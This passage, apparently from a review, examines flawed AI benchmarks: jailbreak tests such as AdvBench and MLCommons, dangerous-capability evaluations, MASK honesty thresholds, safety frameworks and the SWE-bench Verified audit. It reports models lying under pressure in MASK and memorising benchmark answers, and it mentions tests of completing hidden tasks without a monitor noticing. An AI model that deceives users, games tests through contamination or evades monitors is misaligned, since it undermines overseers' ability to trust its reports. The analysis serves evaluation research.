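BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, has a different defect. Its accuracy score ranks models more as a reasoning test would than as a bias test would. Desai and colleagues report this pattern and cite a 2023 factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues that had already grouped BBQ with reasoning. The pattern was at least as strong among models released after October 2024, so it isn't limited to older ones.

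Developers kept reporting BBQ accuracy. Desai and colleagues checked 11 major model releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and three included it: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6. The other eight releases included no bias test.

But developers may keep using BBQ because it has no clear replacement, rather than because of lock-in. They may be like the researcher who knows that the mushroom photographs are flawed but has no others. Tests of bias agree poorly with one another. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark is much closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on a different one.

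TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, is an exception to the pattern of continued use. None of the 11 releases reported results for it or for HarmBench. Both are well known, so fame alone does not keep a safety benchmark in model reports. Academic papers may still use them.

BBQ may be one example of a wider problem. According to Desai and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow the models' general capability. A developer could then raise a safety score just by training a more capable model, and present the increase as progress on safety.

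The results of Desai and colleagues partly support this. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety topics, though the average difference in correlation was only 0.04. More capable models tended to do better on some of these topics but worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The result for unsafe behaviour is unsurprising, because one of the tests in that group measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

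Tests of refusal were an exception. Higher scores on them are linked with refusing harmless requests, so they seem to reflect how cautious a model is more than how capable it is. AdvBench is a refusal test, so whatever its flaws, it probably does not mainly measure capability.

### The signs of lock-in

The evidence on AdvBench and BBQ is uneven:

| Sign | AdvBench | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use continues after the defect is public | Present, but recent use is uncounted | Present |
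| Users cite comparability | Suspected | Unmeasured |
| Corrections spread slowly | Partly present | No agreed correction exists |
| Popularity has little to do with quality | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| A rule names the test | No known rule | No known rule |

The evidence that AdvBench stayed in use comes mainly from Huang and colleagues, who reviewed 37 papers on jailbreak methods published since 2022, chosen because they were highly cited or had appeared at leading conferences. At least 23 of the 37 tested on all or part of AdvBench. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and many came out before StrongREJECT and HarmBench offered an alternative, so the count is better evidence that AdvBench was the standard test than that researchers ignored criticism of it. Nguyen and colleagues still used AdvBench in October 2026, but legitimately, because they were studying the measurement itself. A count of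 ordinary jailbreak papers from 2026 would settle whether researchers still use AdvBench despite the criticism.

Huang and colleagues also write that most of the work uses the keyword scorer, but this seems too strong. Their list shows some form of keyword scoring in about half of the papers, and only a few of those relied on it alone. The others also used people, an AI judge or another automated tool to score the answers. As in the worked model of lock-in, reporting both old and new scores keeps results comparable, but it also means the next author has to report keyword scores to match.

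It is less certain that comparability is the motive. Huang and colleagues think new papers use AdvBench with keywords because earlier ones did, but they say this is speculation. They read the papers but did not ask the researchers about their choice. Habit would explain the same pattern, and so would convenience, since anyone can run a keyword search for free.

Corrections have spread somewhat. Of the 23 papers, more than half used the full list and seven used subsets of 50 requests. These subsets may have been the version without repeats, but Huang and colleagues record only their size. Two of the 37 papers used HarmBench's requests and one used StrongREJECT's, but both came out too late for many of the papers to use. Corrections spread faster than NSL-KDD did if all seven subsets were the cleaned one, and about as slowly if they were not.

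The best study of benchmark popularity and quality is still the one by Chu and colleagues, who found that citations correlated with prominent authors and working code, but not with well-written code. This is weak evidence of lock-in because a benchmark can have good code without being valid. They also had to measure popularity by citations and GitHub stars, since nobody records which benchmarks people actually run. Their data end in November 2024, before most of the work described here.

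The study adds a reason to doubt comparisons between papers. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran as supplied. Many broke because they relied on software that had since changed, and each user had to repair them. Two teams may fix the same benchmark differently and get different scores, and both will report using it. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years in how often the code ran.

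A researcher who gave up AdvBench would also find that many alternatives share its basic design. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks that their makers specified in advance, usually with a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of a known kind of risk, and only seven cover anything else, such as problems that nobody had predicted.

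Only 36 of the 210 tests distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Only 72 specify which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues are judging the tests by the standards of safety engineering, and a test can be narrow without being discredited. For example, a fixed list of jailbreak requests can be a good test of known jailbreak requests. But these limits do give researchers less reason to switch tests, because the new one may be only slightly better.

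No known rule requires anyone to use AdvBench or BBQ. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for evaluations of advanced models without making clear what counts as valid evidence. That leaves developers free to drop a bad test or to keep one that makes their models look good.

### An attempt at a maintained benchmark

One recent project tries to avoid several of these problems by treating a safety benchmark as something to maintain. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, gives its jailbreak benchmark version numbers and has already announced what it wants to improve in the next release. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how it works. It sends each of 264 requests to a model as written and again in versions altered by known jailbreaks. AI judges, calibrated against human ratings,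 score the answers. The result is the resilience gap,

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe rate without jailbreaks} - \text{safe rate with jailbreaks}.$$

Across eight open models, the safe rate fell 7.57 points, from 88.92% to 81.35%. Using the difference between the two rates separates the effect of the jailbreak from requests that the model would have answered anyway. Huang and colleagues found that such requests were one of the faults in older datasets.

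The method has its own problems. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those models may have been robust, they may have misinterpreted the altered requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. The judges tended to call safe answers unsafe, and the results leave out one type of jailbreak because the scoring could not handle it. Maple and colleagues report all of these problems, while the makers of most intrusion datasets did not report theirs.

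MLCommons keeps the exact jailbreak prompts private so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't copy them. This also prevents most outsiders from checking the prompts for errors, and outsiders found nearly all the defects described so far. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see the evidence. Version 1.0 of the benchmark came out only in October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether people will switch to it from AdvBench.

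### What developers use inside companies

Research papers may matter less to safety than their number suggests if companies base their decisions on other tests. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Those four did not use published benchmarks in their companies' safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on user logs and feedback. One participant thought companies published benchmarks partly for publicity, and another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

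Five interviews can't establish that this is typical, but if it is, lock-in to AdvBench distorts the research literature and has little direct effect on which products companies release. Li and colleagues recruited participants through social media and their own professional contacts, and the participants mostly worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not jailbreaks. Whatever companies rely on privately, they still publish scores such as BBQ accuracy, and outsiders usually have only those to judge by. Private tests may have worse flaws than AdvBench, since fewer people can examine them.

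The interviews also suggest that a benchmark's creators, who are best placed to retire it, may not know whom to tell. Some participants did not know whether anyone used the tests they had published. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Li and colleagues add that the field has no settled norms for when to revise or retire a safety benchmark.

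Participants found it hard even to agree on the right labels. One who had worked on mental health said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, despite training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. He saw this as a problem to overcome, while others thought that people have different and reasonable views about safety. Labelling errors in a safety benchmark are therefore harder to establish than duplicate rows in KDD Cup 99, which anyone can confirm. A critic who says that an answer is mislabelled may only have a different view of harm, so the benchmark's users can keep the old label in good faith.

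## Dangerous-capability tests in company reports, safety frameworks and law

The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed made little use of published tests inside their companies, but dangerous-capability evaluations have a more formal role. Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy should ideally work. If a model reaches a set level on a measure of risk, its safeguards must reach a set level on a measure of effectiveness. If they can't, the company pauses development or release. A test score can serve as the measure of risk, so a faulty test can give a model the wrong safeguards.

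### How a score leads to a safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

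For each automated test for CB-1, Anthropic chose a score it would consider notable. That score was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems, the notable score was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. The model met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, well short of the level for even "low concern". Some of these scores come from an earlier version of the model without safety training, because refusals would have made the model look less capable.

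Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and gave it the matching safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption, and protection against theft of the model. The scores probably had little influence on this decision, since Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities.

A test like VCT is most useful while models score below the experts, because a low score then suggests that a model can't help much. Nearly every new model now scores above the experts' average. Even Code World Model, a fairly small open model from Meta, scored 23.8% on a text-only version, compared with 22.0% for experts. The best scores are still below 60%, so VCT is not saturated and can still rank models, but developers can no longer use the experts' average to identify which models need stronger safeguards.

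Other developers compare a model with its rivals instead. Meta released its Code World Model partly because it did no better on dangerous tasks than open models that anyone could already download, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, applies a similar rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Such comparisons need a common test, but both companies ran the rival models themselves, so they could have switched to a new test without losing the comparison.

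A relative rule has a different weakness: if it allows each new model to be slightly more capable than the last, the accepted level of risk can rise a long way without any company breaking its rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited, even though Beam scored 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 models. Only a point separated the top five.

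### What the four best-known tests measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and more on cybersecurity. Its makers left out anything too sensitive to publish, so it tests knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. As Reflection AI points out, a high score doesn't show that a model could combine this knowledge in a long project, or that it would agree to help. The questions and answers are public, so a model trained on them could look more dangerous than it is.

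LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology research. Its parts include questions about findings in particular scientific papers, mistakes in laboratory instructions (ProtocolQA), and DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA). A good research assistant should do well on all of these, so the connection to weapons is indirect. When Meta let models search a collection containing all the relevant papers, they scored much higher on the questions about papers' findings. Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models.

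VCT, made by the non-profit SecureBio with the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to testing the practical knowledge people pick up in a lab. Virologists wrote its questions, which are about experiments that go wrong. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and a model that answers well may still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which a model must break into a practice system or crack a code to find a hidden string. Meta gave each of four models ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge. Code World Model solved ten of the 40 at least once. Meta notes that its tests do not reproduce a real company network defended by people. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out, perhaps because of its safety training, and this may have lowered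 its score.

These tests appear in 2026 reports as follows.

| Test | Reports that give it | Reports that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Meta (May); Reflection AI (November, chemistry only) | Anthropic's lists of biological tests (April and September) |
| LAB-Bench | Meta (May) | Anthropic's lists of biological tests (April and September) |
| VCT | Anthropic (April, June and September); Meta (May); Reflection AI (November) | – |
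| Cybench | Anthropic (April); Meta (May) | Anthropic (September) |

The June report in the table is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. In 2025, OpenAI used parts of LAB-Bench and VCT in its report on o3, and Google DeepMind used versions of both, along with WMDP, in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Tests that developers have dropped

Anthropic has abandoned tests much faster than intrusion-detection researchers did. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. The company judged the test "no longer sufficiently informative" and pointed to CyberGym as a better guide. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. By September, Anthropic had retired CyberGym too, because it was saturated.

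One of the new tests, ExploitGym, measures how many of 869 known vulnerabilities a model can turn into working attacks. It is harder, but one weakness is that an AI judge decides whether each attack used the intended vulnerability, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model being tested. Another test, which uses old flaws in the Firefox browser, may soon be too easy to be useful, since Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

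A saturated test can mislead people before its users drop it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines why some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reports that many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated, and that some of the results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

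Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being tested. A month after Anthropic reported a perfect score on Cybench, Meta wrote that low scores on it highlighted "the current limitations of frontier LLMs". Cybench was still useful for testing the four 2025 models in Meta's report, but it no longer provided evidence about the best models in the world.

The speed with which developers dropped these tests is weaker evidence of good habits than it seems, because a developer loses little by dropping a test on which all its models score close to 100%. It is harder to tell whether developers drop tests that have published flaws, because there are only a few cases. In April, Anthropic left out a set of short computational biology tasks because it doubted the instructions and the scoring. It said this test and others it had dropped had played only a very limited part in earlier decisions.

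In September, Anthropic announced that it would deprecate the DNA-screening test in future reports because a good score may not mean that the DNA would work. The automatic scoring can reject valid designs and accept ones that would never produce a functioning virus. This discredits the test as evidence that a model can design working viral DNA. Anthropic published the result one more time "for completeness", with the warning beside it, which is much better than dropping the test without explanation.

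Reflection AI used a related SecureBio test two months later. Its model often proposed plans outside the strategies the scoring guide recognised, and these earned little or no credit. Nobody checked in a laboratory whether they would have worked. Reflection AI lists the lack of laboratory checks and the use of AI judges among the test's limits.

Anthropic also corrected its Cybench results after finding that its grader had marked some successful answers as wrong, an error that makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The correction changed scores the company had already published, so some differences between the April figures and those in earlier reports have nothing to do with the models.

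### One name for several tests

Several versions of VCT are in use, and they differ most in how a model answers. In the single-answer version, it picks the one correct option. In the multiple-response version, it must select all the correct statements, and no others, from a list of four to ten. Its score is the share of questions it gets exactly right, with no partial credit.

Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability $0.9^6$, or about 53%. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets the whole question right only about 38% of the time, so a difference of 5 percentage points on individual statements becomes a difference of about 15 points in the score.

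This happened with OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both scored 59% on the single-answer version in OpenAI's 2025 report on o3, so there seemed to have been no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio later tested both models on the multiple-response version. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%.

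| Model | Version of VCT | Experts' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Single answer, early set of questions | – | 59% |
| Code World Model (May 2026) | Multiple response, 101 text-only questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Includes images, updated software | 22.1% | 58% |
| Beam (November 2026) | Multiple response, 107 text-only questions from a new release | 21.1% | 52% |

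Mythos 5.1's score in the last column is slightly lower than o3's from 17 months earlier, but the difference in test versions explains this much better than a difference in virology knowledge. The questions also differ between the rows. Reflection AI used the July 2026 release, which has 279 questions, and Beam's score leaves out the 172 that need images, more than half of the test.

Even a company's own scores can shift when it changes its test software. Anthropic updated its VCT software to suit newer models and retested two older ones. Claude Opus 5 scored higher with the old software (0.59 to 0.56), and Claude Mythos 5 scored higher with the new software (0.59 to 0.55). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable because both models score far above the experts' average. But a reader can't tell from VCT which of the two is better at virology.

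Companies' versions of the other tests vary in similar ways. Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because of technical constraints, and reported how often a single attempt succeeded. Meta ran all 40 and counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which produces higher scores. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory instructions, as open-ended questions because multiple choice was too easy and unrealistic.

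Companies use the same WMDP questions but collect models' answers in different ways. Meta let models write a response and then extracted their choice. Reflection AI gave the model a question and four options, and took whichever of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. This second method gives a model no chance to reason first, even if reasoning would improve its answers.

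These variations are often improvements. The open-ended ProtocolQA is probably a better test than the original, and a text-only VCT is the only sensible choice for a model that can't read images. But because the versions share a name, readers may think their results are comparable when they no longer are. Users of CIC-IDS2017 had the same problem because they used one name for six versions of the data.

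### How much the reports disclose

Readers could allow for these differences if reports described them fully. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, who wrote the answer key, which version of the model took it, how experts did, and what score would have led to a different conclusion. Because the standard covers only how well a report describes a test, a developer could meet it with a full description of a bad test.

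Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting those met only in part, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23.

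Developers could often fill the gaps with a single sentence. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for VCT but left out the experts' scores, while the other two reports did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added expert scores for all six chemical and biological tests in the Gemini report and found that the model beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the rest. Their comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts on VCT, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test and Gemini the easier one.

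None of the three reports gave an example question, fully explained how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or said what would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed, so typical reports at the time were probably worse. However, all three came out before STREAM existed, and the researchers who judged them against that standard had helped to write it. They did send their assessments to the companies and consider any objections.

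The later reports seem better in some respects. For each of its four tests of biological knowledge, Reflection AI gives the release date, the number of questions, the scoring rule, the experts' score and a paragraph on limitations. It also says that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and that it removed the sign so that correct answers would count. But three reports from 2025 and a few from 2026 are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry.

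Comparisons within a single report are the most reliable, because one team ran every model in the same way. Between reports, a reader can usually trust only very large differences, and only after checking that the models were given the same version of the test. A claim such as "far better than experts at virology questions" may be reliable, but a claim that one company's model is four points more dangerous than another's almost certainly isn't.

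### Thresholds that name a test

Besides reporting a test score, a company can make it a condition for release, as xAI did in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of honesty. It also required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological weapons. It listed WMDP among the benchmarks for measuring dangerous knowledge.

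MASK is an alignment evaluation. Its 1,000 scenarios pressure a model to contradict what it believes, and an AI judge compares its response with what it says without pressure. An evasive answer counts as honest. The plain honesty score also counts a response as honest if testers can't establish what the model believes, but the normalised score excludes these cases.

Meta's results for Code World Model suggest that a limit of "less than half" is less precise than it sounds. The table applies that limit to those results, although Meta had no such rule.

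| How the test was run | Honest | Dishonest | Under half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, plain score | 52.6% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Final answer only, normalised score | 44.8% | 55.2% | No |
| Reasoning visible to the judge, normalised score | 55.5% | 44.5% | Yes |
| Final answer only, normalised score, with instructions to reason about conflicts | 56.8% | 43.2% | Yes |

The same model passes or fails MASK depending on testing choices that the benchmark's name doesn't specify. The margins of error are about three points, so some of these results could fall on either side of the pass mark. The model's reasoning often includes its actual belief even when its final answer does not, so showing the reasoning to the judge raises the score. For a user who sees only the final answer, the failing score is probably the most relevant.

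VCT would cause the same difficulty. If a framework required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 40%, both o1 and o3 would need them based on the single-answer version, but only o3 would need them based on the multiple-response version.

Naming a test in a framework can also make the test harder to replace. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. A company that replaces a faulty test may therefore appear to be lowering its standards, which gives it a reason to keep the test.

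The limit on restricted queries avoids some of this because it doesn't name a public test. A company can replace poor questions without rewriting its policy. But it can also make the test easier to pass, and outsiders who haven't seen the questions can't tell.

Most companies avoid firm numbers in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words like "severe" with no measurable definition, and companies said they "may consider" steps such as pausing. The scores reflect what the frameworks promise, and a company may do more in practice. But vague promises are hard to break, so these frameworks leave a company free to drop any test, good or bad.

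According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally. Reaching one suggests that a model may have reached a dangerous level, but is not conclusive. Anthropic publishes a notable score for each test but bases its decision on all the evidence. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish in advance which combination of results would change their conclusion, while leaving them free to revise it.

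This flexibility can let a company set aside a worrying result. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, could run campaigns to manipulate people, and the model scored in the range for the higher of the company's risk levels. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both are good reasons to doubt the result, but the simulated people were part of the test from the start. If a high score is too weak as evidence to raise an alarm, the test is not much use as a warning.

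### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

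A test can become legally important without either rule naming it. If a company writes into its framework that a model must pass MASK, it could face a fine for releasing a model that fails, even after critics have shown the test is flawed. The company could amend the framework first, but it would have to notice the problem in time and explain the change. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving the test out, so the threat of fines may encourage vague frameworks at least as much as it locks companies into particular tests.

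*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Code's evaluation requirements. The Code lists 13 capabilities, including offensive hacking and knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and 9 tendencies, such as making things up or resisting correction. The lists include no benchmarks, so a developer can test knowledge of weapons with WMDP, VCT or a private test of its own.

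Prandi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has met the Code. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code they test. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

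Their conclusion is plausible, but these figures are a poor measure of the gap. The six benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA and some general ones, such as MMLU, and did not include WMDP, LAB-Bench, VCT or Cybench. Adding those four would improve the coverage of hacking and biological weapons, but not of self-replication or evading oversight, which need quite different tests. Anthropic, for example, tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing.

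The Code requires signatories to assess certain risks and explain how they assess them. Commentators argue that existing benchmarks fall short of this requirement.

### Private tests, expert trials and judgement

Flaws in the public tests matter less if companies base their most important decisions on other evidence. Anthropic, for example, used none of the four well-known tests to decide whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2. It relied on specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help, an exercise with teams of biologists, and two private tests of biological design. It decided that the model falls short of CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produces new ideas, judges strategy poorly and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. A multiple-choice test would have revealed little of this.

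The answers to private tests are also less likely to be in a model's training data. Meta built two such tests with outside experts, who wrote questions about working with organisms that resemble those used in weapons but are less dangerous.

But expert trials have weaknesses that a large benchmark doesn't. In Anthropic's chemistry trial, two experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. In the exercise with biologists, the best team of generalists beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. This might mean that the model can replace scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about, but with only five teams, it might also be luck.

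Reflection AI ran a trial that asked 20 people with no scientific training to plan a difficult procedure with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but most of this apparent safety advantage for Beam came from one Kimi user, who scored 56. The other nine Kimi users averaged about 1.1, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges this and concludes that neither model gave beginners much help.

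Judgement is even harder to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's junior researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their opinion is useful because they know the work well and had used the model, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

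In September, Anthropic again cited its own experience using the model as its main reason for thinking that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers. It also reported measurements of how fast its research was progressing, and METR's outside testing produced consistent findings. Together these make a stronger case than a survey alone, but most readers still have to take the internal evidence on trust.

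Developers could make private evidence easier to check without publishing dangerous details. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether it required a model to recall facts or to plan, and suggest that one example question with the sensitive parts removed would have helped. If even that is too risky, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the full details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Someone other than the developer would then be vouching for the test, but readers still couldn't look for errors themselves the way Engelen and colleagues did when they read the source code behind CIC-IDS2017.

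## How SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were given up

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are two sets of programming tasks. Anyone can download Verified and the public part of Pro and check them for errors, which outsiders can't do with a company's private tests. AI developers long treated Verified as the standard measure of how well a model writes software. OpenAI, which had created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July. These reversals are the best recent test of whether a field can drop a dominant benchmark.

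### How a task is built and scored

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turns real software repairs into test items. It uses resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It pairs each issue with the pull request that resolved it, which contains a programmer's change to the code and usually some new tests. A model gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write its own change, called a patch, without seeing the tests.

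The grader runs two groups of tests on the patched code. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch broke nothing else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular repair, so some tests rejected other patches that worked. Some issues were also too vague to solve. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to remove those with either problem, and it released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

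OpenAI wanted a reliable coding test partly for safety reasons. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. A fault in the benchmark could therefore distort a judgement about risk. For example, tests that reject correct patches make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

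### The February audit

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

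OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct patch didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the task description, and 5.1% had other faults.

One of the flawed tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs:

1. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show that a variable `a` holds text.
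2. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a new function and named it `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name.
3. Suppose a model fixes the problem correctly but calls its function `read_hint`.
4. The hidden test file begins by importing `get_annotation`. Python can't find it and stops with an error before running any test in the file.
5. The grader marks the task as unsolved, although the diagram is now correct.

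OpenAI also looked for contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. All three models showed signs of having been trained on some of the tasks. For example, Gemini reproduced details of the issue and the original fix when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that some answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised the scores.

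Outsiders had already warned about the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. In March 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* pointed out the opposite fault, that the tests cover too little of the code and can accept wrong patches.

Later studies suggest that this second fault is also common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to generate stricter tests, which rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from the 30 best public submissions. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor overturned 26.8% of the passing patches by finding, for each one, a test that it failed and the original fix passed. Both figures may be somewhat high, because a correct patch can behave differently from the original fix. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that new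 SWE-ABS tests for 53 of the 500 tasks had to be revised or removed because they were tied to how the original fix behaved.

### How models passed the flawed tasks

OpenAI's percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks ($0.594 \times 138 \approx 82$), or 16.4% of the full set of 500. The audit covered only the 138 tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the other 362. If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%.

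Models soon passed that limit. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, run by a company that tests models independently, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. It failed only 15 tasks, so even if all 15 were among the flawed ones, it passed at least

$$82 - 15 = 67$$

of them. Another 15 models on the leaderboard also scored above 83.6%. They come from several companies, so the explanation can't be a quirk of one developer's training.

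The models may have memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the software it was repairing. But GPT-5.2 and the other two models that OpenAI questioned score only 75% to 76% on Vals AI's leaderboard, so remembering some tasks is not enough to reach 97%.

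Better models may also be better at guessing unstated requirements, which is a different skill from fixing bugs. The line that imports `get_annotation` also imports the function `get_visibility`, so a programmer who follows the project's naming habits could easily guess the right name.

The tests may have changed. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's developers have fixed many technical problems over time, and *TestJack* (2026), a study of how to audit coding benchmarks, warns that results depend on which version a tester uses. But there is no evidence that anyone rewrote the tests for most of the 82 tasks, so revised tests probably explain only a small part of the change.

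Finally, the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly. OpenAI said the flaws made tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which is hard to reconcile with at least 67 passes. A test that rejects some correct patches is unfair, but a model can still pass it by writing a patch it accepts. The flaws are real, but models seem to have been able to get around many of them.

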